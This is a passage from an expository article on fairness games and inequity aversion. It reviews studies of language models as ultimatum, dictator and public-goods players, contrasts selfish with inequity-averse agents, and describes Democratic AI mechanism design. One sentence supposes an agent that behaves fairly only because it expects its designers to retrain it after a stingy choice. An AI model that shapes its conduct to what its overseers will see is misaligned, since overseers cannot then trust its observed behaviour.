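The Sursurunga are harder to match because they reject generous offers as well as stingy ones. An agent would reject offers above 84% if its β were about 1.24, which is more than Fehr and Schmidt allow. Such an agent would also throw away its own money in other games to reduce its lead over another player. Henrich and colleagues suggest a much narrower motive for the Au and Gnau, the wish to avoid obligations.

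## Language models as players in fairness games

Language models learn about fairness from text rather than from a formula. Developers first train them to predict large amounts of human writing, which includes many accounts of fair and unfair deals, then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people like and, in newer models, answers that solve problems correctly. The models' choices in fairness games give some idea of whether norms learned from human writing survive reinforcement learning.

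Early models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seemed to play fairness games roughly as people do. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reviews evidence that models almost always accept ultimatum offers of half or more and almost never accept offers below 10%. It also describes a comparison by Mei and colleagues, who found that a model's choice was, on average, more probable under the distribution of human choices than a randomly chosen person's choice was.

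That comparison is weak evidence that a model behaves like people, because it can favor a model whose choices vary less than theirs. Suppose 40% of people give half in a dictator game and 10% give each of six other amounts. A model that always gives half makes a choice that 40% of people make, while a randomly chosen person's choice is shared by only 22% of people on average. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) compared whole distributions of choices, with 1,000 sessions per model, and found that only a fine-tuned GPT-4o could reproduce the human distribution.

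### Gifts, refusals and penalties

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested eight models in six games, with 100 trials per model and game. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The prompts explained the rules without naming the game, and added that everything else, including future interaction, was uncertain.

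The models divided 100 points in the dictator game and, as responders in the ultimatum game, stated the lowest offer they would accept. In the public goods game, four players each chose whether to put 100 points into a pot, which was doubled and split equally among all four. Two other games measured punishment by letting the model give up 6 points to remove 30 from an offender. In one, the offender was a partner who had not returned the model's generosity, and in the other, it was a participant who had taken points from another participant.

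| Model | Dictator gift | Lowest offer accepted | Contributed to the pot | Punished own partner | Punished for someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 10% | 96% | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 7% | 20% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 8% | 2% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 10% | 23% | 90% | 95% |
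| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 22% | 0% | 79% | 100% |

These models gave generously as dictators but demanded little as responders. Their lowest acceptable offers averaged between 7% and 22% of the sum, compared with about 41% for the people in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment. An agent that practiced against such responders would learn to make low offers that most people reject.

A model can't spend points, so it loses nothing by refusing them. Its choices are closer to a person's answers to hypothetical questions than to costly punishment. Refusing does have a real cost when a model bargains for a client. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people consider it no less appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to do so.

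### What reasoning changes

In all four model families, the reasoning version gave less in the dictator game and contributed less often. Li and Shirado also changed the prompt to make GPT-4o reason more. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered in one step, but in 33% when it had to write out 15 steps first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut contributions by 58%. Li and Shirado compare this to a study by David Rand and colleagues in which people who decided faster were more likely to contribute, although researchers still dispute what that result means.

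The size of reasoning's effect on contributions depends heavily on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99 trials without extended thinking and in 93 with it. This is a cleaner comparison than GPT-4o against o1 because it turns reasoning on and off in the same model, while o1 may differ from GPT-4o in other ways. DeepSeek-V3 seldom contributed even though it isn't a reasoning model.

A model that gives less can be closer to the human average. In Dana, Cain and Dawes's comparable ordinary dictator game, people gave 27% on average, closer to DeepSeek-R1's 28% than to GPT-4o's 50%. But R1 gave almost the same amount every time, while people's gifts range from nothing to half.

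The evidence on punishment is also mixed. o1 and Gemini's reasoning model punished less than their counterparts, but DeepSeek-R1 required higher offers in the ultimatum game than DeepSeek-V3 did and punished slightly more often on someone else's behalf.

Li and Shirado then had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of only o1. These figures appear to be the group's gains from contributing, which cannot exceed 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding. GPT-4o contributed less over time and o1 contributed more, but groups with two of each ended up contributing less than half the time.

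*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a more complex version of the game, based on a 2006 experiment with people by Gürerk and colleagues. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent chose between a group without sanctions and a group whose members could reward or punish each other. A reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost 1 and took 3 from the recipient. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6.

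| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | close to 0% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
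| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The last five rows are reasoning models, and all of them contributed less than the other four. But within o3-mini, contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, so reasoning doesn't simply wear cooperation away. (The results for o3-mini at high effort and for o1-preview come from a single run each, and the others from five.)

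Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasize that people mostly punished while every model preferred rewards. The ratio does not measure how much a model punished, but average payoffs allow a rough estimate. As in the 16-city study, a contributed token adds 0.6 to total earnings and a punishment destroys 4, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. The payoffs therefore imply about 2.6 punishments per agent per round for o3-mini at high effort, 1.1 for Llama and almost none for GPT-4o. In this experiment, the reasoning models contributed less but did not clearly punish less. Neither the ratio nor the estimates show how often the models punished contributors.

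### Newer models and training on payoffs

These models all date from 2024 and early 2025, and their rates may not apply to newer ones. *M3-BENCH* (2026) includes GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in an ultimatum game, but its scores cannot be converted into acceptance rates. *BehaviorBench* (2026) covers models as recent as Claude Opus 5, but it measures how well they predict people's choices.

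Reasoning models mostly learn from problems with correct answers, so training on game payoffs tests more directly whether optimization removes cooperation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about splitting. Agents trained with the Advantage Alignment method cooperated with each other and with a partner that always cooperated, but defected against one that always defected. They also avoided exploitation by agents trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

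So a model can keep cooperating after training on payoffs. But the partners in these tests were all artificial, and none would punish an agent for cooperating.

### Recalling a famous experiment

If a language model rejects an offer of 2 points out of 10, it may be repeating a result from its training data. It may instead be playing a person described in the prompt who would reject the offer. Or it may have a disposition to refuse unequal deals, which should also appear in unfamiliar games and when the prompt assigns no personality.

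*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) argues that models may be reproducing published findings, because the papers are probably in their training data. Some prompts make this very easy, such as the one in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), which tells the responder that it is taking part in an experiment called the Ultimatum Game.

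There is good evidence that language models find equilibria more reliably in familiar games. Studies have reported that leading models usually find them in textbook games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), performance dropped to 34% on random payoff tables with two options per player and no descriptive labels, and to 2% on tables with five. Judging fairness takes much less calculation, so it may not show the same drop.

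To test whether language models are recalling a fairness game, researchers have to change it. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) changes the game in several steps. One version keeps the payoffs but changes the story and the names of the actions. In the most heavily altered ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points instead of nothing. The models face each of nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, 20 times in the standard game and 20 times in this altered one.

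A model that plays the altered game as if it were the usual one would accept 37 points in both, although rejecting earns more in the altered one. Comparing the two games is essential because a responder who insists on a third of the sum, whatever the rules, makes the more profitable choice for seven of the nine offers in the altered game without noticing the change. Altered payoffs test whether a model responds to incentives, but the version with a new story is the better test of a fairness disposition, because a dislike of unequal splits shouldn't depend on the story.

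Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini, changing the parameters of the game and rewriting the prompt as a narrative. Llama largely kept cooperating and o1-mini largely kept defecting. This consistency makes it less likely that the models were reproducing one particular memorized experiment, though a public goods game may be easy to recognize in any story.

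### Playing a part

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) assigned greedy, fair or selfless personalities to six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Pairs of agents bargained over $10 for up to five rounds in a total of 2,700 games. The agents almost always picked a strategy that suited their role, and greedy proposers opened with a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 games.

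However, the models were only mildly greedy when playing greedy characters. Yadav and colleagues expected a greedy person to claim at least 70% of the money as proposer and to hold out for at least 60% as responder. Two such players could never agree, yet greedy pairs reached a deal in about 94% of games, and greedy proposers ended up with only 60 to 64% of the money on average. The researchers suspect that training models to be cooperative makes it hard for them to play selfish characters, but they did not test models from before that training.

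Some agents also had to reason about their own or their partner's beliefs, desires and intentions, which psychologists call theory of mind. Thinking about the partner brought opening offers about 16 cents closer to the expected human range than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did, but not reasoning at all brought them almost as close, at 14 cents closer than step-by-step reasoning. Thinking about both players helped more with acceptances, bringing them 25 cents closer than step-by-step reasoning did. Most of these effects did not hold up when the analysis accounted for the games not being independent.

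These results are only weak evidence about rejection as punishment. A responder who refused an offer before the last round could still get a better one. The human ranges are also rules of thumb drawn from earlier studies, not the choices of people with the same assigned personalities.

Emotions can also change how often a model rejects offers. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced emotions in versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, either by describing the emotion in the prompt or by adding a pattern associated with it to the model's internal activity. The models responded to unfair offers from pots of $5 to $15. Sadness and disgust increased rejections in most of the models, as earlier experiments had found in people.

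Models given an emotion in the prompt tended to reason about it calmly and then act on it, as in "because I feel X, I choose Y". This looks like role-play, and in other tasks it led to exaggerated behavior, such as never gambling when mildly afraid. Changing models' internal activity generally had smaller and more gradual effects, which obedience to the prompt cannot explain because this method involves no written instruction.

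Tak and colleagues suggest that the ultimatum results may be consistent because the training data describe the game and its emotional effects so well. But being well known isn't enough to make a model reproduce a human behavior. People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it, and the models showed the reverse of this famous endowment effect. For example, the smaller Qwen3 model's average selling price for an item was $5.17, while its buying price was $7.89.

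### Looking for a stable disposition

If language models had a stable dislike of unequal outcomes, their choices in different games should be consistent. Li and Shirado's results can be used to check this with the Fehr–Schmidt model, in which α measures how much a player dislikes having less than others. A responder whose lowest acceptable offer is 10% has an α of about 0.13. In the game where the partner gave nothing back, the language model has 50 points and the partner has 200. Paying 6 points to take 30 from the partner narrows the gap by 24, which is worthwhile only if α is above 0.25.

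GPT-4o fits this prediction, since it accepted low offers and punished its partner in only 13% of trials. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash do not fit it, because they accepted offers just as low but punished their partners at least 90% of the time.

GPT-4o's choices no longer fit the model when the victim is someone else. In that case, the thief has 130 points, the victim 50 and GPT-4o 100. With an α of 0.13, GPT-4o would need a β of almost 1.5 to pay to punish the thief, well above Fehr and Schmidt's limit of 1. Yet it paid in 98% of trials. It may have a rule against stealing from others, separate from any concern about its own share, or it may have taken the prompt as a request to judge the thief.

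Prompt wording can also affect how models play. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) presented the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs in different ways and found significant differences in cooperation between some of them. Changing how the prompt displayed earlier rounds also had an effect. A rejection rate from a single prompt is therefore poor evidence of a disposition, though these results don't prove that models have none, since people react to framing too.

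### Whose norms the models resemble

Any claim that a model acts like people depends on which people it is compared with. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their human ranges come mostly from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) populations. Li and Shirado tested their models only in English and caution that this choice and cultural biases in the training data may have affected the results.

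Comparing average choices can easily mislead. For example, o1's lowest acceptable offer of 7% is almost the same as the Tsimane average, but this is no sign that o1 has learned Tsimane norms, because a model whose choices as a responder hardly depend on fairness would also accept such offers.

Researchers have also asked models to play members of particular societies. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists a study that simulated small-scale societies in dictator and ultimatum games and tested whether acceptance depended on an agent's tribe. A model could produce differences between tribes from stereotypes, so to show cultural knowledge it would have to reproduce the actual pattern, including the Sursurunga's refusal of very generous offers. Even then, the model might have memorized Henrich and colleagues' published results, so the best test would use a society with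 unpublished results.

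## Anticipating punishment versus sharing the motive

A language model that offers half of a sum may dislike unequal splits, or it may have learned from text that people reject low offers. The same uncertainty about motive applies to any agent that treats people fairly, and it matters most when people cannot punish unfairness.

### Telling the agents apart

Consider two agents that propose how to divide 10 units. The selfish agent cares only about its own earnings but knows the invented acceptance curve from the first section, on which 92% of people accept an offer of 4. It offers 4, which earns the most. The inequity-averse agent has the Fehr–Schmidt utility function with α = 1 and β = 0.6. If a responder accepts an offer of s, up to half, this agent's utility is

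(10 − s) − 0.6 × (10 − 2s) = 4 + 0.2s

Both this utility and the chance of acceptance rise with s, so the agent offers 5. It doesn't need to know the acceptance curve, as long as raising the offer, up to half, never lowers the chance of acceptance.

Offers of 4 and 5 are too similar to reveal much about motives. Changing the game makes the difference clear:

| Game | Selfish agent | Inequity-averse agent |
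|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ultimatum game | Offers 4 | Offers 5 |
| The responder cannot reject | Gives 0 | Gives 5 |
| The sum is 20, but the responder believes it is 10 | Offers 4 | Offers 10 |
| The responder accepts any positive offer | Offers 1 | Offers 5 |
| The agent can pay to punish someone who shortchanged a stranger | Never punishes | Punishes if the offender is far enough ahead of it |

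With the hidden sum, the selfish agent expects to earn 14.72. If responders knew that the sum was 20, the agent would have to offer 8 and would expect only 11.04. The fourth test works only if the agent knows that its partner accepts anything, because a selfish agent that doesn't know this still offers 4 and looks fair.

For the last test, suppose someone has kept 8 units and given a stranger 2. The inequity-averse agent has 5 and can pay 1 to take 3 from the divider. Punishing raises the agent's utility from 2.6 to 2.9. If the agent has 10 units instead, punishing lowers its utility from 7.0 to 5.7. The agent punishes the divider for being richer than the agent, not for how the divider treated the stranger. An agent that wanted to defend strangers might punish in both cases.

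Weak fairness motives are harder to detect. An agent with β = 0.3 offers 4 in the ordinary game and gives nothing when the responder can't reject, just as the selfish agent does. A more sensitive test is whether an agent gives when giving takes nothing from its own supply. Hughes and colleagues built such a test into one of their small games, where an agent that starts with twice as many apples as its neighbor can press a button that gives the neighbor more. Guilt-like agents pressed it significantly more often than selfish ones.

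All these tests assume that the agent expects no later consequences. If it expects its designers to retrain it after a stingy choice, they have a kind of veto, and even a selfish agent may give half.

### The argument that anticipation is enough

If a partner model correctly predicts how people respond to every policy the agent could adopt, the policy with the highest predicted return also has the highest actual return. That policy is a best response, so its generalization gap is zero by definition. A fairness motive cannot improve on that return and may lower it. The inequity-averse agent has a gap of 0.62 in the ordinary game, and without the veto it gives away 5 units it could have kept.

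Small errors in the model can produce only a small gap. If the predicted return of each policy is off by at most ε, the prediction can be ε too high for the chosen policy and ε too low for the best one, so the gap between their true returns is at most 2ε. If every predicted acceptance rate is within 5 percentage points of the true rate, predicted returns for offers of 1 to 5 are off by at most 0.45, and the gap is at most 0.90.

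But the limit on errors has to hold for every policy, including ones that rarely appear in the data. An agent that picks whatever looks best tends to pick what its model overrates, as with rare ultimatum offers. In Bakhtin and colleagues' work on Diplomacy, clones of human players blunder more than people, so an agent that trains against them misjudges positions that are safe only if the defender gives accurate orders turn after turn. That agent still scored 23% in games with people, while DORA, which had no human model, scored 13%, so even a flawed human model may be much better than none.

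Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) report more encouraging evidence in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*. They studied a game in which four people repeatedly receive shares of a common pool. Each player keeps part of their share and returns the rest, and the returned amount grows by 40%. Neural networks trained to imitate earlier players accurately predicted earnings and inequality in new groups, even under allocation rules absent from the training data. However, one of those rules was only a blend of equal and proportional shares, and the training games had also included such blends.

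The model's predictions also depend on people continuing to behave as they did when it learned about them. In a later experiment with the common pool, groups played three games in a row. Their earnings rose from the first game to the third under a rule that a neural network had learned, but fell under a rule that paid people in proportion to what they had last returned. A model of first-time players would have underestimated later earnings under the learned rule and overestimated them under the proportional one. Retraining on new data can correct these errors, but only after the agent has acted on the old predictions.

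The generalization gap measures only what the agent loses, a more basic problem that even a perfect and stable partner model wouldn't fix. In the game with the hidden sum, the selfish agent keeps 16 out of 20 whenever the responder accepts, and its gap is zero. The agent that offers 10 earns at most 10, so its gap is at least 4.7. By this measure, the agent that treats its partner fairly has generalized worse. A better partner model can even make a selfish agent less fair, because the agent can better predict when people won't notice unfair treatment or can't respond to it.

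So anticipation is enough to close the gap, but it protects people only as far as they can detect unfairness and make it costly.

### The argument for a shared motive

An agent that dislikes inequity treats people fairly even when they can't defend themselves, and it depends less on knowing whom it faces. Under the acceptance curves for the Tsimane and the Gusii, an agent that always offers half of 100 earns 37 less than the best offer would with the Tsimane and 5 to 10 less with the Gusii. A selfish agent that mistakes the Gusii for the Tsimane offers 10 and earns 55 to 60 less than the best offer would. The fair agent earns less than it could when people would accept a lower offer, but it avoids this larger loss.

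A fairness motive can also earn the agent money as a responder. If people know that an agent accepts anything, they can offer it 1 out of 10. An agent with α = 1 rejects anything below a third, so a selfish person who knows this has to offer at least that much to get anything. But this benefit doesn't require the motive, because a designer could give a selfish agent the same fixed threshold and announce it.

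The most practical objection is exploitation. People can leave the cleaning to an agent with something like guilt, and many Americans took the money when a machine had trusted them. If the agent bargains for a client, its generosity also comes out of the client's money. A client who asked for help dividing a sum might be surprised that the agent gave half of it to someone who could not have objected to getting less.

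Envy is more dangerous to the people who meet the agent. Hughes and colleagues' envy-like agents removed a richer neighbor's apples for no gain, even though the neighbor had only started in the better room. An agent with α = 1 would also give up 1 unit to take 3 from any person at least 2 units ahead, whether that person had cheated or been lucky.

A designer could remove the envy by setting α to zero and keeping β. The agent wouldn't punish people for being richer, but it would accept any ultimatum offer unless the designer added a threshold. It seems safer to build in only a reluctance to take too much, and to let the agent refuse or punish only under explicit rules about what people have done.

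### Predicting antisocial punishment without copying it

An agent that doesn't expect antisocial punishment will misjudge what contributing is worth in Muscat or Athens. That is a reason for the agent to include such punishment in its model of its partners, but not to punish that way itself, which would destroy money and could provoke revenge.

Behavioral cloning does not separate anticipating punishment from sharing the motive for it. A policy trained to copy people from a city with much antisocial punishment would also learn to punish contributors. Diplodocus does separate the two, because it predicts that others will stay close to human habits but chooses its own moves largely for reward.

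A selfish agent would still punish a contributor if it predicted that the target would then contribute enough to repay the cost. Where people punish contributors as harshly as free riders, its best response is to contribute nothing, so predicting punishment correctly does not make it cooperate. An inequity-averse agent with β at zero or above has much less reason to punish contributors, but it will not anticipate such punishment from others if it assumes that everyone shares its motive.

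### Choosing rules by vote

Inequity aversion also assumes that equal payoffs are fair, which is not obvious when people start with different amounts. Suppose one player has 10 coins and three others have 4 each. The richer player puts 5 into a shared fund and the others put in all 4. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, from 17 to 27.2, and one could divide it by any of these principles:

| Principle | Richer player receives | Each other player receives |
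|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Instead of choosing a principle themselves, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a neural network to divide the fund in a way that people would vote for. They proceeded in four steps:

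1. They trained neural networks to imitate how people contribute, using games from several thousand pilot participants.
2. They modeled votes. A simulated player was more likely to vote for whichever rule had paid it more relative to its starting coins.
3. They used reinforcement learning to find a rule that won as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian one, the strongest rival in a simulated tournament.
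4. They tested the result with new people and used the new data to repeat the process.

In the tests, groups of four played ten rounds under each of two rules and then voted. Each rule's chance of being used in the final paid rounds equaled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. One player always had 10 coins per round, and the other three each had the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins.

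| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained with reward-maximizing players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

(The 54.5% may be slightly too high. It uses a total of 1,744 votes, but the counts for the separate starting conditions add up to 1,768, which would give 53.8%.)

The learned rule mostly rewarded people for the fraction of their starting money they contributed, but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It therefore compensated for unequal starts while still penalizing free riding. The human referees had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote, yet they did too little to reward poorer players who gave generously.

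The rule trained with reward-maximizing players also has a generalization gap, measured in votes. When starting amounts were unequal, it paid mainly the three poorer players, who could outvote the richer one. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. The simulated reward-maximizing players voted by the same formula as the human-like ones, so the main difference was how they contributed. They adjusted their contributions step by step to raise immediate earnings, so more farsighted reward maximizers might have produced a better rule.

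Koster and colleagues' method is still a form of anticipation. The network predicts votes much as a selfish proposer predicts rejections, and it needs no fairness motive. What changes is the objective, which now includes what people think of the result. Accurate predictions remain just as important. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), compares simulated and real votes for the learned rule against the liberal egalitarian one:

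| Coins per round | Simulated players | People |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

The simulation predicted a narrow win everywhere. It missed both the large win with equal coins and the apparent loss under the greatest inequality. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) caution in *Deep mechanism design* that results from simulated economies are only as valid as the models behind them.

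Votes are also an imperfect measure of what people consider fair. After voting, participants said which rule was fairer and which would leave them better off. Both answers predicted their votes, but expected personal gain was by far the stronger predictor. The voters came only from the UK and the US, and did not know whether a person or a machine had divided the fund. They could judge only what they saw, so a rule with hidden unfairness might still win.

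Majorities can also vote to take from minorities. Here, the richer player could stop contributing, which worked like a veto. A minority with nothing to withhold would not have that protection. Koster and colleagues suggest that designers could add minority safeguards to the objective.

Later work has used other objectives. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), for example, looks for allocation policies that sustain cooperation and resources when people share only with their neighbors. In the 2024 common-pool study, the network maximized the players' total earnings. It learned to cut off players who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then bring them back with a generous offer. About 65% of its games lasted to the end, and in more than half of those, all four players were still receiving shares. Under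 the proportional rule, 60% of games lasted to the end, but none of them had all four players still receiving shares.

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates the network. It divides the fraction (R/200)²² of the pool equally, where R is the pool's current size and 200 its maximum, and the rest in proportion to what people last returned. The equal part rises from about 10% when the pool holds 180 units to 100% when it is full.

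A retrained network earned players more in total than the simple rule, but players clearly preferred the simple rule. They found it fairer and easier to understand, and would rather have played under it again. Part of this preference may be because the researchers could explain the simple rule to players in advance but couldn't explain the network's. A network trained to win votes rather than raise earnings might have learned something closer to the simple rule.
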